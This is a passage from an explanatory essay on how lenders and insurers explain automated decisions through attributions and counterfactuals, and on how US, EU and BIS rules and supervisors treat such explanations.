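Suppose the insurer's average premium is £500 and this customer pays £600. Her driving history added £40, her vehicle £30, her location £20 and everything else £10. The percentages are correct as shares of the extra £100. The same percentages, and so the same explanation, would also be correct for a customer who pays £400 because these factors lowered the premium by the same amounts, and for one who pays £501 because they added 40p, 30p, 20p and 10p.

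Percentages are harder to interpret when some contributions are positive and others negative. Suppose driving history adds £30, the vehicle subtracts £20 and location adds £5, so the premium is £15 above average. The insurer can divide each contribution by the net change of £15, or it can ignore the signs and divide each by their total of £55.

| | Driving history | Vehicle | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
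| Contribution | +£30 | −£20 | +£5 |
| Share of the net change | 200% | −133% | 33% |
| Share of the total movement | 55% | 36% | 9% |

Shares of the net change keep their signs and add up to 100%, but few customers would understand a share of 200%. If the only contributions were +£30 and −£29, the shares would be 3,000% and −2,900%. Shares of the total movement look more sensible but don't show whether an input raised or lowered the result. The woman whose loan application the bank refused would learn that her income had a 13% influence on her result. She would probably conclude that she earns too little, although her income counted in her favour.

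The insurer could avoid all this by giving amounts, as in "Compared with our average customer, your driving history added £30 and your vehicle saved you £20". The comparison has to stay in the sentence, because the amounts depend on the reference data.

### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

Lenders usually give reasons without numbers. A lender can find these reasons in a chart by taking the few inputs that raised the estimated risk most and describing each in plain words. In the woman's chart, these are a missed payment in the past year (+16 points) and high debts relative to income (+10). Her letter would give both reasons but leave out the 38% estimate, the 25% limit and the sizes of the two contributions.

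The ranking can change with the comparison group. For example, the reference data might contain one applicant like A, who had no problems, and three like D, who had a low income and a missed payment, with the bank having approved only the one like A.

| Compared with | Missed payment | Debts | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four applicants | +5 | +15 | −6 |
| The approved applicant | +20 | +12 | 0 |

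The top row lists debts first because most of the other applicants had also missed a payment, while the bottom row lists the missed payment first. If everyone in the reference data had missed a payment, the applicant's missed payment would drop off the list, even though the bank would have lent to her without it.

Approved applicants are the more natural comparison for someone who wants to know why the bank refused her and not them, but they also differ from each other. Under the bank's rule, a person with a missed payment and no other problem has an estimated risk of 22% and gets a loan. If the bank compares the woman with that person, her debts explain the entire 16-point difference and her missed payment explains none of it. The bank should therefore choose its comparison group before it sees any cases. Otherwise an employee could pick whichever group produces the least awkward reason.

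Related inputs can also make the list of reasons repetitive. A model with four slightly different measures of someone's credit card balance could give the same reason four times. The bank can add up the contributions of such inputs before ranking them, as long as the combined reason stays specific. For example, "high credit card balances" is more useful to an applicant than "credit history," which is too vague.

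### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual statement describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, the bank could tell the woman, "If your debts had been 40% of your income or less, we would have approved the loan". The bank can check this by running the model again, without using attributions. The statement shows what would have been enough to get the loan, whereas the attributions show why her estimated risk was above average.

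Another applicant has an estimated risk of 46%, raised by her low income, high debts and a missed payment. Fixing only her debts would lower the risk to 30%, and fixing only her income would lower it to 38%, both still above the limit. If she read "high debts" in her refusal letter, paid them off and applied again the next month, the bank would refuse her again. To be approved, she would need to fix both her debts and her income, or wait until the missed payment was more than a year old. Either would lower her risk to 22%, but she could not tell from a list of reasons that waiting was enough.

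In a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute (part of the Bank for International Settlements, or BIS) on how regulators should treat these methods, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations. They quote an example in which a lender tells an applicant that they were refused because their income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. The statement about £45,000 may be true, but giving income as the reason may mislead, since lower debts might also have been enough.

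A counterfactual is the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the output. Finding it requires a rule for comparing different kinds of change, such as whether another £5,000 of income is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment. A counterfactual may also suggest something impossible, such as being ten years younger. A lender could offer the customer two or three changes she can actually make, and explain that they reflect its current rules and aren't a promise about her next application.

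### Refusal notices in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons for refusing credit to be specific and to give the principal reasons. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

In its official interpretation of the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. To choose the reasons, the lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

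Sample forms list common reasons, but under the interpretation's comments on those forms, a lender may not tick the closest one if it isn't the real reason. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The CFPB had also published two circulars about how these rules apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusals based on complex algorithms, and the second (2023) covered lenders who use the reasons on sample forms even when those don't match what their model did. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules* (2025). Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, because Regulation B and its official interpretation remain in force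 and neither makes an exception for complicated models.

A bar chart wouldn't satisfy Regulation B by itself, because the applicant needs reasons stated in words. The attributions behind the chart can supply those reasons if they are faithful to the model. Interventional SHAP is safer than observational SHAP, because a lender using the observational version might name a factor its model never used.

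### The European Union's right to an explanation

In the leading European case, a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment had found her unable to afford the contract.

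An Austrian court ruled that this information was insufficient. When another Austrian court had to enforce that ruling, it asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to provide. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Even if its model is complicated, the company has to give an explanation that is concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't meet that requirement.

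An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and a year's list of scores from the same calculation so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice suggested that a national court could accept a much simpler explanation, a counterfactual statement telling a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that exempted trade secrets.

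The right covers credit scores from outside companies as well as decisions by the lender's own software. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under a 2023 ruling a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

An influence chart alone would probably not be enough. "Equal weight" already describes influence, and a chart of it would have shown bars of equal length. CK still couldn't have worked out how the company reached its result. A bank would have a much better chance if it supplied the chart with the data it used, the 38% estimate, the 25% limit and one or two changes that would have led to approval. This is a prediction, because the Court of Justice leaves the decision in each case to national courts.

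### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right is limited to automated decisions, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people base on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain clearly the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

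Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, and an amendment passed that summer did not change this date. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems, which Mondaq notes include credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the Act generally applying from August 2026.

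The amendment leaves it unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. The Act will also generally cover operators of systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might therefore stay outside Article 86 for years, although the GDPR would still cover its automated refusals.

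A bar chart would meet only part of Article 86. It could show which inputs most affected the estimated risk, but not what the estimate was used for. The applicant would also need to know whether a loan officer reviewed the estimate, whether the officer could overrule it, and what else the officer considered.

### What a supervisor needs

According to the IAIS, technical information for auditors and supervisors can include how the insurer collected its data and processed the results, which features mattered most, why it made its technical choices and how it manages the risks. A bank's file on the loan model would also need the attribution method, the reference data, error rates for different groups and the results of faithfulness tests. A supervisor couldn't tell from refusal letters alone whether the reasons in them were accurate.

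Global charts don't reveal mistakes in individual explanations either. A supervisor can catch these by drawing a random sample of refused applicants, having the bank rerun the model with each counterfactual from their letters, and counting how many lead to approval.

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the usual methods can produce explanations that are unfaithful, unstable or not valid for a wider population. They add that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A supervisor therefore can't simply set a minimum score for explanations. The paper suggests that banks may need several methods to meet the needs of different readers, though the experiments on disagreement showed that using more methods can also produce more conflicting answers.

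The paper also looks at official guidelines on model risk in five countries. Few mention explainability directly, but many imply it, for example by expecting directors to understand models well enough to challenge them. The guidelines also set stricter requirements for riskier models. A model that nobody can explain is likely to be rated high-risk, so, as the paper notes, the rules make explainability most important for the models that lack it. Models bought from other companies are even harder to explain, because the seller may refuse to reveal how they work.

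### Trading explainability for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors sometimes accept a model that falls short of their explainability standards, provided that it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. As a possible first step, developers would have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler models under a range of conditions. The exception would apply only if the shortfall was limited, and would take account of how risky the use was. It would also come with safeguards:

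- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results;
- continuous monitoring, better control of data and human oversight;
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme situations;
- for the most consequential uses, readiness to withdraw it quickly if it performs badly.

The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A bank benefits from a low figure, so supervisors could allow complex models only for some types of risk, or set a stricter minimum for the capital requirement, regardless of the model's result. The paper's views are not official BIS policy.

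The argument for the trade-off is that a ban on hard-to-explain models could leave banks with worse estimates of risk and customers with worse service. The size of that loss depends on the data. The paper itself cites Canadian work that casts doubt on whether complex models always predict better, and the readable pneumonia model was as accurate as the unreadable ones. Comparing models first is therefore the most useful part of the proposal, because the bank may find that it doesn't need an exception.

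The safeguards also protect the bank better than they protect a refused customer. A model can be stable, closely monitored and easy to switch off while rejected customers still have no idea why they were refused. An exception from a supervisor's standard wouldn't free a lender from Regulation B or the GDPR. But a lender can often give a correct counterfactual by rerunning the model with changed inputs, even without understanding its internal workings.

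### Project Noor

Supervisors usually depend on a bank's own account of its model. Project Noor aims to give them tools to examine models independently. The BIS Innovation Hub in Hong Kong leads the project, with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. BIS's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a planned prototype that will use plain-language explanations and simple graphics to help supervisors check how transparent, fair and robust a model is. The partners also planned to work with banks and AI companies over 12 months, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project*.

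The project page still described Noor as ongoing in August 2026 and gave no results, so there is no evidence yet that the tools work. The BIS says that Noor won't prescribe a common standard and that banks remain responsible for explaining their own models.

### Whether to require these displays

The best reason to require explanations is that they give people something to challenge. If the bank's letter names a missed payment and the woman never missed one, she can prove it and ask for a new decision. If it gives only her low score as the reason, she may never discover the mistake. Preparing explanations can also reveal problems to the company. The IAIS warns that an insurer that doesn't understand its model could charge too little for certain risks without noticing, and eventually be unable to cover its claims. It also warns of unlawful discrimination.

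The main objection to relying on attribution displays is that the company usually chooses them. A bank facing a complaint can select the method, the reference data and the way it groups inputs, and several charts may be defensible. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Bordt and colleagues (2022), who argue that such explanations fail when the two sides have opposing interests, partly because the explanations are ambiguous and easy to manipulate. A legal duty to provide a chart could then give companies an easy way to look accountable. An accurate display could also miss the problem, as when a model discriminates through postcodes but the chart shows that group membership has no influence.

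CK's case supports both arguments. Without a right to an explanation, she would have had no grounds to demand one. But the explanation she first received contradicted the decision, and she had no way to check it against the company's records. A rule that required only a chart would have left her in the same position. Lenders should also have to keep good enough records for a regulator or court to run the model again and check whether the stated reasons are true.

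The IAIS accepts that adequate explanations may be impossible for some very complex systems, such as those that combine images, audio and text. For these systems, it recommends limits on what the system can do, human oversight or, where the risks are high, a simpler model. For a small loan, the inputs fit on one page and readable models often predict about as well as complex ones, so there seems to be little reason to let a lender use a model whose refusals it can't explain.
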